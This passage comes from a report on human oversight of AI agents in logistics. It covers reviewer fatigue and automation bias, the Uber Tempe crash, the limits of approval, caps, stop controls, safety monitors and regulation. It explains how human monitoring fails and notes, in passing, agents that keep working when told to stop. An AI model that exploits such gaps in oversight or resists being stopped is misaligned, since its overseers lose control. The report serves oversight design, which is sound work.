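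Whether the smaller team is less safe depends on how well reviewers keep concentrating. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 decisions are bad, and the escalated 5% include 60 of them. If reviewers catch 70% of the bad decisions they see, the small team stops 42 and the large team stops 70. But each member of the large team reads 140 decisions a day, of which one or two are bad, while each member of the small team reads 125, of which about 15 are bad. If the monotony reduces the large team's catch rate below 42%, the large team stops fewer bad decisions than the small team, with almost 18 times the staff.

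*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with two programs that guard a coding agent, one escalating five actions a day to a reviewer and the other five hundred. Every escalation uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes careless approval more likely, so the second program can look safer than it is. The paper therefore treats oversight partly as a question of how to allocate limited attention.

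A company can also cut costs by allowing 20 seconds for each review, which is long enough to read the agent's summary but hardly enough to check it. Eight people can then review all 10,000 decisions in about 56 hours of combined work, and the records still show a human approval for every action.

### Why people stop checking

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined chemical plants, power stations and aircraft in which a machine did the routine work and a person took over when something went wrong. She argued that automation can make the person's remaining task harder.

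Attention is one problem with relying on human approval. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening. She concludes that alarms must do this monitoring, but that leaves open who would notice if an alarm failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

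Another problem is loss of skill. An operator who only watches gets no practice, and may perform like a beginner when a fault requires an expert. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. A freight company could face this within a few years, when its first supervisors, who spent years booking hauliers themselves, are replaced by people who may never have booked any.

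The person also needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who comes to a screen in response to an alarm doesn't have this knowledge. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a refrigeration unit may run harder to make up for a leaking door. The temperature stays normal until the unit reaches its limit, and then the load warms quickly.

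Later research named related habits. *Automation bias* is accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* is favouring an answer because it was the first one seen, which happens when a reviewer reads the agent's choice before thinking about the case. *Automation complacency* is checking too little because the system usually works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to AI agents and adds *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Experts are affected too, especially when working slightly outside their own field.

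Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that if developers train agents on people's feedback, poor oversight can produce worse agents, which then need better oversight. A logistics company would run this risk if it treated every careless "yes" as evidence of a good decision. The paper reviews existing studies and argues for a position, so it doesn't measure how large these effects are among planners.

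Better agents make the attention problem worse. Someone who reviews 140 decisions a day sees a bad one every day if 1% are bad, but only about once in seven working days if 0.1% are. The total harm may still fall because there are fewer mistakes to miss, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator supervised the software but did not approve its actions in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software and the operator did.

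The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the software to delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe.

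The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the collision.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference,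 although Volvo's simulations suggest this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle again and kept the factory braking on. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds, and Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problems. The changes suggest that companies can make supervision more reliable, but a car with two people watching it needs more staff than an ordinary car, which removes much of the saving from automation.

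### Who takes the blame

In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLive (2023). Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber, as Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* reports.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had already used the crash to raise a wider concern about who gets blamed when automation fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

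One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the control room's design and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault deserved more of the blame.

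The Tempe crash fits the idea less well, because Vasquez could have stopped the car and chose to watch television. But her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's. She had no say over the disabled emergency braking or the smaller crew, and a company that relies on one person staying alert for hours should expect some people to fail.

In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Bhatt describes a future in which people are "less in the loop and more on call". An agent asks a doctor whether a patient's legs are swollen, or asks a planner to confirm a purchase, and then carries on. Bhatt claims that companies collect these confirmations to shift liability to the person who clicks. He offers no evidence of that intention, and a confirmation before payment also protects the buyer from a wrong order. His proposals are useful even if he is wrong about the motive. He would log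 every question an agent asks a person, limit how many it may ask in an hour, and keep the developer accountable when the agent seeks a confirmation to shift responsibility.

In a warehouse, such a log could also record what the reviewer's screen showed and how long the reviewer had it open. If a planner approved a bad transfer after 15 seconds, with 200 more requests waiting, an auditor should look at staffing before blaming the planner.

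### How people oversee AI agents

Evidence about agents built on language models is recent and comes mostly from programming. The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch this requirement off.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approval to supervision as they gain experience, rather than giving up oversight.

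That is a reasonable interpretation of users' habits, but the study doesn't show how many errors either kind of oversight missed. Not every interruption catches an error. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks. Even experienced users didn't interrupt in about nine turns out of ten. Some of those turns surely needed no correction, but nobody knows how many. Anthropic sells the agent and argues against laws that would require approval of every action, so it has an interest in the more favourable interpretation.

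Anthropic warns that these habits may not carry over to other work. People can test software, compare versions and review it before release. A planner can't run tomorrow's deliveries twice to compare plans, and delivering the wrong pallet uses fuel and driver hours that can't be recovered. Checking a shipment may also mean walking to the dock, whereas a programmer can run a test without leaving the desk. Warehouse supervisors may therefore learn more slowly when to trust an agent, or may trust it without good grounds because they seldom see its errors.

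Nearly half of the agents' tool calls through Anthropic's general developer API were for software engineering. Only 0.8% of all calls there appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A logistics agent that dispatches lorries would probably take irreversible actions far more often.

Experiments with known errors give a better idea of what people miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others it contained either a defect that made a check fail visibly or a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

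A failure in a warehouse can be visible, like a stopped conveyor, or silent, like a transfer of 120 cases to a shop that needed 12. If the transfer had a valid product code and there was enough stock to fill it, every screen would look normal until the lorry arrived.

Better displays may not be enough to make human approval safer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The existing display listed the agent's steps and summaries, and people using it missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A company that judged such a display by speed and user satisfaction would wrongly conclude that it had made oversight safer.

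Much less is known about oversight during ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and that research in real settings is only beginning.

### Oversight at the speed of the system

Some critics think a person will always be too slow. In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) argues that rules written in advance and investigations held afterwards can't control a system that makes thousands of decisions in the time a committee takes to meet, so oversight must run continuously, at the speed of the system. In his example, a company's AI chooses suppliers, timing and logistics. The company may create jobs for monitors and exception handlers, but Rohde thinks these people only service a system that has already decided. The paper is conceptual and contains no data.

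Rohde is right about machines that move in milliseconds, and about systems that make more decisions than anyone has time to read. But a decision made in a second may not take effect for hours. The agent chose the cold store in under a minute, but the trailer needed 36 minutes to get there. A person can oversee that decision if the alert reaches them early enough and they have the authority to turn the lorry round.

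Bainbridge offers a more practical division, based on how fast a fault develops. If people can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If a failure takes only seconds, an automatic response must handle it. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the process. By this standard, a planner can supervise the rerouting of lorries, but a warehouse shouldn't rely on a person to stop a forklift.

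### Where approval works

The evidence against constant approval applies less to occasional approval. A reviewer who gets four requests a day can spend 20 minutes on each and is much less likely to approve them by habit. Approval is most useful when requests are rare, the action can wait, and the reviewer has information the agent lacks.

Suppose an agent proposes closing a loading dock for six hours to clear a backlog elsewhere. A shift manager can walk to the dock, see that contractors have already blocked the alternative dock, and refuse, even if the manager is no better than the agent at scheduling. But a planner at head office who sees the same dashboard as the agent has little to add, except perhaps a better sense of what looks odd.

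This fits the earlier experiments, in which people's overrides often made results worse but helped when people knew something that was missing from the data. It also answers part of Bainbridge's objection that people face an "impossible task" when they have to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough. The shift manager instead checks the facts behind the decision. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later paper on Bainbridge's work, adds that the variability of human behaviour, which designers often treat as a fault, is indispensable.

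To reduce anchoring, a company could ask reviewers to write down their own choice before they see the agent's, but this takes time. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. The extra effort may be worthwhile for four decisions a day, but with 140, reviewers would probably still hurry, clicking through two steps instead of one.

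### Counting what reviewers catch

A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many they refuse. Airport security similarly uses software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In a warehouse, the software must block each planted action even if the reviewer approves it, or the test will send real goods to the wrong place.

Suppose the company plants 50 errors over a month and reviewers catch 35, a catch rate of 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 81%, so the company should not draw conclusions from a small change the next month. It can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If they caught 42 real errors in the same month, the estimated total is 42 ÷ 0.7 = 60, so they missed about 18. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about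 as hard to spot as the real ones, so the company should plant silent errors as well as obvious ones and report the two catch rates separately.

It also needs to count good decisions that reviewers refuse. Someone who refuses everything catches every error and stops the warehouse.

Planted errors can change the behaviour they measure. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers that tests occur, and revealing each planted error after they have answered, should limit this loss of trust. Testing too often will also make reviewers more alert than in ordinary work, so the measured rate at which they catch errors will be too high.

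To test supervision, the company should plant faults and measure how long people take to stop the action. If the median is 90 seconds and a misrouted pallet reaches the lorry after 60, people are stopping most such mistakes too late, even if they watch carefully.

The same planted errors can test the automatic checks. A line of code that compares an order with its spending limit should catch every order over the limit. If it does, people can stop looking for those orders and have more time for errors that no rule describes, such as the blocked dock.

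## Which limits are proposed on an agent's authority?

Most proposals let agents carry out routine, reversible, low-cost actions and leave the rest to people, because reviewers can check only so many decisions carefully and should focus on those where a mistake would do the most harm. In September 2026 the news site Infobae reported this advice from an academic analysis of transport and logistics, which it did not identify. In that account, strategic, high-impact or hard-to-reverse decisions still need human judgement.

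The AI Decision Matrix, from the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT CISR), is a better-documented proposal. It sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* describes ambiguity as low when the data clearly determine the answer and people agree on it, and risk as low when an error has little impact and is easy to reverse. Routine decisions, which are low on both, are good candidates for automation, while strategic decisions, which are high on both, need a strong human lead. MIT CISR drew on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. These interviews are evidence of what managers find workable, but they don't show how often agents make mistakes in companies that follow the matrix. The briefing's main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more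 than fifty agents, where a bad decision is unlikely to cause physical injury.

Software vendors recommend much the same split. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) want agents to act within guardrails and people to validate critical decisions (Metzger works for the software company SAP). Tellius' *Agentic AI in Supply Chain* adds two criteria: how quickly an error shows, and who is accountable for the outcome. It would let an agent rebalance stock between two distribution centres but leave the choice of a new sole supplier to a person.

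Executives seem to agree. MH&L News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports that 84% of the 1,000 executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini said people must keep the authority to validate AI decisions. The share expecting fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% in 2025 to 25%. But only 22% of the organisations had piloted or implemented agents, so many of these executives were judging something their company had never tried. That 22% is also far below the 56% at large-scale deployment in the MIT and Mecalux warehouse survey. Either warehouses are well ahead of the rest of the supply chain, or the two surveys count different things as agents.

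### When delegating costs less

"Routine" and "low-cost" are vague, but a short calculation makes them more precise. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, H the harm a wrong action does, r the share of wrong actions a reviewer would catch, and D the cost of waiting for the review, including the reviewer's time. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of each action is p × H. If a reviewer checks it first, only the missed errors do harm, but the company pays for the wait:

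expected cost with review = p × (1 − r) × H + D

Delegating is cheaper when p × H is less than this, which simplifies to:

p × r × H < D

The left side is the harm a review would be expected to prevent. With invented figures, the rule gives opposite answers for a pallet and a load of medicine:

| | Moving a pallet | Sending a load of medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong action, p | 2% | 2% |
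| Share a reviewer would catch, r | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Harm of a wrong action, H | $40 | $200,000 |
| Harm prevented by review, p × r × H | $0.56 | $2,800 |
| Cost of waiting, D | $2 | $150 |
| Cheaper choice | Delegate | Review |

With the same p and r, review is worthwhile for pallet moves when an error costs more than $143, and for the medicine when it costs more than about $10,700. A company therefore can't use a single dollar threshold to define "low-cost" for all its operations. The rule also assumes that reviewers never refuse a good action. If they sometimes do, D should include the cost of those refusals.

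Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, proposes a similar test as part of a design for controlling AI that runs factories and supply chains. Under this test, review is worthwhile if the expected loss from letting the system act alone exceeds the yearly cost of reviewing. The test leaves out r, so it assumes that reviewers catch every error. If a misplaced pallet cost $120, the expected loss would be $2.40 per move, and a $2 review would pass the test. But the reviewer would prevent only $1.68 of that loss, so delegating would still be cheaper.

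### How long an action stays reversible

The rule has no separate term for reversibility because reversibility affects H. A misplaced pallet costs $40 only if someone finds it before the lorry leaves. Suppose it costs $900 if it reaches the wrong shop. If staff find 95% of misplaced pallets in time, the average harm is 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $900 = $83, and delegating is still cheaper. If they find only half, the average harm is $470, a review prevents $6.58 of it, and the company should pay for the review. The two cases differ only in how well the company checks where its pallets went.

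An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. A planner can cancel a lorry at no cost until the driver sets off, and fairly cheaply until the last suitable motorway exit, but after that the lorry has to finish the trip. A rule that classes diversions as "reversible" should therefore include a cutoff point. A company can extend the period by holding each of the agent's transfer orders for ten minutes before releasing it, which gives a supervisor time to cancel.

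### Where the rule fails

The rule can't settle decisions that might injure someone, because the company saves the cost of waiting while the worker bears the risk. A company could put a money value on that risk, as governments do for reducing the risk of death when they plan roads, but the worker would still bear it. A company should first limit the risk of injury, and apply the rule only to actions within that limit.

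Poor reviewers also distort the result. If a hurried reviewer caught only 2% of wrong medicine loads, each review would prevent $80 of expected harm at a cost of $150, so the rule would support delegating even though the expected loss would still be $4,000 a load. The rule only compares acting with a reviewer to acting without one, so the company has to ask separately whether the load should leave at all.

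A new agent's error rate, p, is unknown. After n independent decisions without an error, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Delegating pallet moves is cheaper if p is below 7.1%, which 42 correct moves in a row would support. For the medicine, p must be below about 0.11%, which would take 2,800 correct loads to support. A depot that sends two loads a week would need almost 27 years to collect that evidence. Ambiguity makes this harder, because experts who disagree about which decisions were wrong can't count the errors.

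The rule also treats each action separately, although an agent can repeat one mistake a thousand times. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an agent has misread the warehouse layout and will send all of a night's 1,000 pallets to the wrong aisle. A $2 review isn't worth paying for if each pallet is considered separately, but a reviewer who catches the error on the first pallet also prevents the other 999. That review prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × $40,000 = $560 of expected harm, probably far more than a few minutes' delay would cost. The harm may exceed $40,000, because the staff can't put back 1,000 pallets before the morning lorries leave. A company should therefore apply the rule to a batch of actions that could fail for the same reason, and have someone check the first few after any change.

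### Raising and lowering an agent's authority

Since p is unknown at the start, a company can give an agent little authority and add more as evidence accumulates. Kuffner, chief technology officer of the warehouse robotics company Symbotic, calls this a "trust ramp" in *Physical AI in the supply chain*. The agent progresses from analysis to insights to recommendations to supervised autonomy. For example, it might first report that aisle 14 is congested, then point out that two fast-selling products are stored there, then propose moving one of them, and finally move it while a person watches.

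Kuffner doesn't say what evidence should move a system up or down the ramp. He writes that such a system can easily become too complex for any one person to understand its state in real time, which is a problem because the ramp's highest level relies on human supervision.

A company could set its own tests. For an agent that transfers stock between two warehouses, they might look like this:

| What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up |
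|---|---|
| Recommend transfers | 300 recommendations, including a holiday week, with an error rate low enough for delegation to be cheaper |
| Transfer stock after approval | Two months in which planners refuse few transfers and catch most planted errors |
| Transfer up to 20 pallets at a time, under supervision | Three months without a serious error, and supervisors who stop test transfers before loading |
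| Transfer up to 100 pallets at a time, under supervision | None, but regular audits continue |

The planted errors in the second row guard against careless approval. The evidence also has to come from similar work. An agent's perfect record on bottled water in March is little evidence of how it will handle ice cream in July, and an overall error rate of 2% could hide a much higher one for chilled goods.

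Lowering an agent's authority should be faster than raising it, because lowering it by mistake causes delay, while raising it by mistake can lead to the loss of a load. Software could lower the authority automatically and leave a named person to restore it. Suitable triggers for a reduction include a serious error, a failed test of the stop button, a run of forecasts that don't match confirmed results, and a new version of the model.

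New versions will be the most frequent of these. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) point out in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* that models, instructions and tools change within days or weeks, while robots and vehicles stay in use for years or decades. After an update, the agent has the same login and job, but its record comes from the previous version. A company that repeated every test every few weeks would never finish, so it may do better to freeze the version and update only when the gain justifies new tests. Addington would require a person to approve every change to the model.

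Forecasts that stop matching reality are harder to use as a trigger. Addington tested an alarm that goes off when the difference between the predicted and actual states exceeds a threshold, using public datasets that included turbofan engine wear and machine vibration. At the lowest threshold, the alarm caught 96% of the genuine drifts, but 59% of its alerts were false. At the highest, only 11% of alerts were false, but the alarm missed 37% of the drifts. If every alert lowered the agent's authority, most of the demotions at the lowest threshold would be unwarranted. A company could use both thresholds, so that an alert at the lower one prompts a person to check and an alert at the higher one cuts the agent's authority at once.

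### Caps, permissions and owners

At every level of authority, caps can limit the damage an agent does before anyone notices. A cap on the value of each order isn't enough, because an agent that may spend $1,000 at a time can place twelve orders of $900 in a minute. It also needs a cap on its daily spending.

A cap on rate limits how often it may act. If a wrong pallet move costs $40, staff usually notice a fault after two hours, and the company can accept a loss of $2,000, the agent may make 25 moves an hour:

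$2,000 ÷ ($40 × 2 hours) = 25 moves an hour

If the warehouse needs 60 moves an hour, the staff have to notice faults within 50 minutes. Better monitoring therefore lets the warehouse give the agent more authority without increasing the possible loss.

A cap on area keeps the agent's robots out of certain places, such as an aisle where people are working or the floor in front of a fire exit. The robots' control software should enforce this cap, since an agent working from stock records may not have a robot's exact location.

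Caps are of little use if the agent can change them. Under the principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, a user gets only the access needed for the task. An agent that books lorries must be able to create a booking, but doesn't need to edit the list of approved hauliers. Addington recommends separate user accounts for agents, with permissions that mirror those of staff. Agents also need a limit on how many orders they can place in a given period. A buyer who may spend up to $10,000 an order never needed one, because they place perhaps a dozen orders a day, but an agent could place hundreds.

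Each agent also needs a named owner, who can change its limits and has to explain its actions. The person formally named may be the wrong one. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that the authority a company documents often differs from the authority people exercise, and that human judgement has quietly made up for the gap. For example, the rules may let a dispatcher use any approved cold store, but every dispatcher knows to phone the night manager before using the one by the harbour. An agent following the written rule would use that store without phoning.

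Shariff proposes scoring this gap using decision logs, interviews and maps of who consults whom, but acknowledges that the method is untested. A simpler precaution is to ask the dispatchers about such habits before giving an agent their job. Shariff also notes that agents shift power towards whoever sets their goals and permissions. If a software team can raise the spending cap without asking the transport manager, the manager is named as the owner but doesn't control the cap.

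### Stopping the agent and working without it

Companies need a working way to stop an agent, and they can't assume they have one. Sensei Enterprises' *How to Keep Agent-Based AI Systems in Check* (2026), an article for lawyers, cites an MIT-led study of dozens of widely used agent systems. In some cases, users had no clear way to shut the agent down once it was running.

A stop control should withdraw the agent's access, so that it works even if the agent ignores messages or has crashed. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, as the Stockholm café's second email to the licensing department showed. The control also has to deal with orders the agent has already sent. If 35 tasks are waiting in the warehouse system when a supervisor blocks the agent's login, the robots will carry out all 35 unless the control also holds the queue. A useful test has whoever is on duty press the stop button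 during a busy shift, and measures the time until the last affected machine is in a safe state.

Then people have to do the work by hand. Suppose six planners used to make 900 bookings a day, and two remain after the agent takes over. Those two can make 300. The company should decide in advance which 300 come first, probably medicines and food that will spoil, and keep a list of open orders and hauliers' phone numbers outside the agent's system. The planners also need practice, for instance one morning a month without the agent.

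### The safety layer

Caps limit what an agent may order, but a permitted order can still send a robot towards a person. A safety layer watches the physical situation itself and can override the agent whatever it has decided. One well-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the work well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. In a warehouse, this would be the agent and the software that carries out its plans.
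- A simple controller does the work less well, but engineers have shown that it keeps the machine within safe limits.
- A monitor reads the machine's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller when the state nears a boundary.

The boundary has to lie well before the accident, at the last point from which the simple controller can still recover. For a mobile robot and a person walking towards it, the monitor must start braking at a distance of at least:

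d = v × t + v² ÷ 2a + w × (t + v ÷ a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect, a the rate of braking and w the person's walking speed. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before and during braking, and the last gives the distance the person covers in the same time. For a robot at 2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking of 1 metre per second squared and a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the required distance is 0.6 + 2.0 + 3.7 = 6.3 metres. A boundary of 2.6 metres, which leaves out the person's movement, would let the robot hit someone walking towards it. At half the speed, the full distance falls to 2.9 metres, so a robot that slows down near people can work much closer to them without constantly stopping. A real design would add a margin for sensor errors.

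In this arrangement, engineers have to prove the safety of only the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them, not the agent. These three parts are small enough to test thoroughly. Sha's example in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) is the Boeing 777, which has an advanced flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-tried control laws of the Boeing 747.

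The monitor should return control only when the machine is well inside its limits again, or the two controllers may keep swapping. It should also run on the machine, because a monitor that depends on the warehouse network would fail whenever the network did. Morabito and Tatipamula argue that fast reactions belong on the machine and strategy on distant computers.

A safety layer can't react to what its sensors miss, such as a person behind the end of a rack, so robots have to slow down at blind corners. It also needs a boundary that engineers can specify. They can specify one for distance, temperature or weight, but not for what counts as an unwise promise to a customer.

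Stock is an intermediate case. The reorder rule that triggers an order at 170 cases could serve as the simple controller, if each order were for a fixed quantity. The agent could place any order that kept the total on the shelf and on order between 100 and 600 cases. If an order would break that limit, the monitor would discard it, and the fixed rule would run until a planner had investigated. The fixed rule is crude, but it won't place an order for 50,000 cases. The policy check can also refuse a bad order, but it has no controller to take over the buying.

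### When a halt is dangerous

The simple controller often just stops the machine, but that isn't always the safe choice. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, published ten laws for industrial AI agents in February 2026. The fifth requires a human override, a safe shutdown and a fall back to simpler control modes. As van Schalkwyk and Whiteley explain in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, an abrupt halt can leave physical equipment in an unsafe or undefined state. Logistics has plenty of examples:

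| Equipment | What an immediate halt could do | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless lorry on a motorway | Leave it standing in a live lane | Slow down and pull into a safe place |
| Cooling unit on a food trailer | Let the load warm up | Keep cooling at a fixed temperature |
| Crane carrying a pallet | Leave the load hanging over an aisle | Lower it to the nearest clear position |
| Robot during a fire alarm | Block the way out | Move slowly to a marked bay, if the path is clear |
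| Ordering agent | Leave shops without food | Switch to the reorder rule |

The right response also depends on the fault. The crane should lower its load if the agent has failed, but should hold still if the position sensor has failed, because the system can no longer detect what is underneath. A single emergency stop button for a whole warehouse may be right for an electrical fire but wrong for most other problems. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each machine and each likely fault, then test how the machine reaches that state.

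### Four proposed frameworks

Two of the best-known sets of voluntary guidance come from public bodies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations in any industry. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, so these principles apply more directly to cranes and conveyors than Singapore's framework does. The other two proposals are the Digital Twin Consortium's ten laws and Addington's design, the Reality Control Loop.

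| | Limits on the agent | Role of people | Protection against failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Restrict its autonomy, tools and data before use | Approve actions at significant checkpoints | Test before use, then monitor |
| CISA and partners | Use AI only where the benefit justifies the risk, and keep language models out of safety decisions | Oversee the AI and remain responsible for safety | Build in fail-safes and include AI in incident plans |
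| Ten laws | Set hard boundaries and check every action against them | Override at any time, in roles matched to the level of autonomy | Fall back to simpler control modes |
| Reality Control Loop | Sort actions into three tiers by a risk score | Veto within 30 seconds, or give two signatures | Stop when results drift from predictions |

All four proposals keep some authority with people, but they differ on how firm the limits should be. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want the software to make it impossible for an agent to break a critical rule. They also want identical situations to produce identical validated actions. A language model may choose differently each time, so in practice the consistency has to come from a check outside the model. The Reality Control Loop is more permissive, because an action in its middle tier goes ahead if nobody objects within 30 seconds, even if the operations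 centre is too busy to respond.

The ten laws would also let a company change a rule for all its agents at once. That prevents one depot from using outdated limits, but it also spreads a mistyped limit to every depot. A company could test each change at one site first.

The evidence for all four is thin. Singapore's framework and the CISA principles are guidance, and neither is based on a trial that compared sites following it with sites that didn't. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley list compliance tests as a future phase. They say digital twins, software models kept in step with real equipment, already work in hospitals, factories and mines. That shows companies can run digital twins, but not that the twins keep AI agents within set limits. Van Schalkwyk works for XMPro, a software vendor, and he and Whiteley recommend that agent developers consider partnerships with digital twin vendors.

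Laboratory work gives some indirect support for limiting an agent's authority. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* reports that autonomous agents' success in simulated supply chains depends on guardrails, as well as on the choice of model, the data the agents receive and the wording of their instructions. The result therefore doesn't show how much the guardrails contribute.

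Addington tested the Reality Control Loop in a simulation with one warehouse, three suppliers and one transport lane. Depending on the thresholds, it blocked valid actions in 1.8%, 4.2% or 9.7% of all cases. In a network that takes 10,000 actions a day, it would block between 180 and 970 valid actions daily. Addington doesn't report how many harmful actions the loop stopped, so the results don't show how much harm the limits prevent. Three practitioners, from industrial security, risk and compliance, also reviewed the design and found that it fitted existing company procedures.

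The published scoring rule has a fault that none of this testing exposed. An action that costs more than $10,000 scores 50 points, however large the cost, while one that opens a valve or heats something scores 100. Under the most permissive thresholds, the system acts at once on any score below 60, so an order for $5 million would go out without review. The other two settings would give the operations centre 30 seconds to veto it. The threshold for requiring two signatures is 80 points or higher, depending on the setting, so no purchase order could reach it on cost alone, although Addington lists large purchase orders among the decisions that should need two signatures. A score that rose with the size of the order would fix this.

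## What do law and safety standards require, and who answers for harm?

Companies can ignore voluntary frameworks, but they have to obey the law. Most of the law that affects a logistics agent is older than AI agents and applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The rules therefore depend mainly on what the agent does:

| Agent's task | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
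| Plan freight | Contract law and limits on drivers' hours | Contract law and limits on drivers' hours |
| Assign work to people | AI Act, if the agent judges workers individually | Workplace-safety law and some state laws on quotas |
| Command machines in a building | Machinery Regulation and workplace-safety law | Workplace-safety law, backed by industry standards |
| Drive on public roads | EU vehicle approval and national traffic law | Federal vehicle and haulage rules, state traffic law |

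A single agent may do several of these jobs and come under several sets of rules at once. In the EU, the rules are also changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after this date |
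| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, and matching requirements for machinery |

Sellers whose high-risk systems are on the market before the relevant AI Act date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until they significantly change its design. They may replace an agent's language model every few months, which would end the exemption if it counts as a significant change, but no court has ruled on whether it does.

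### Planning freight

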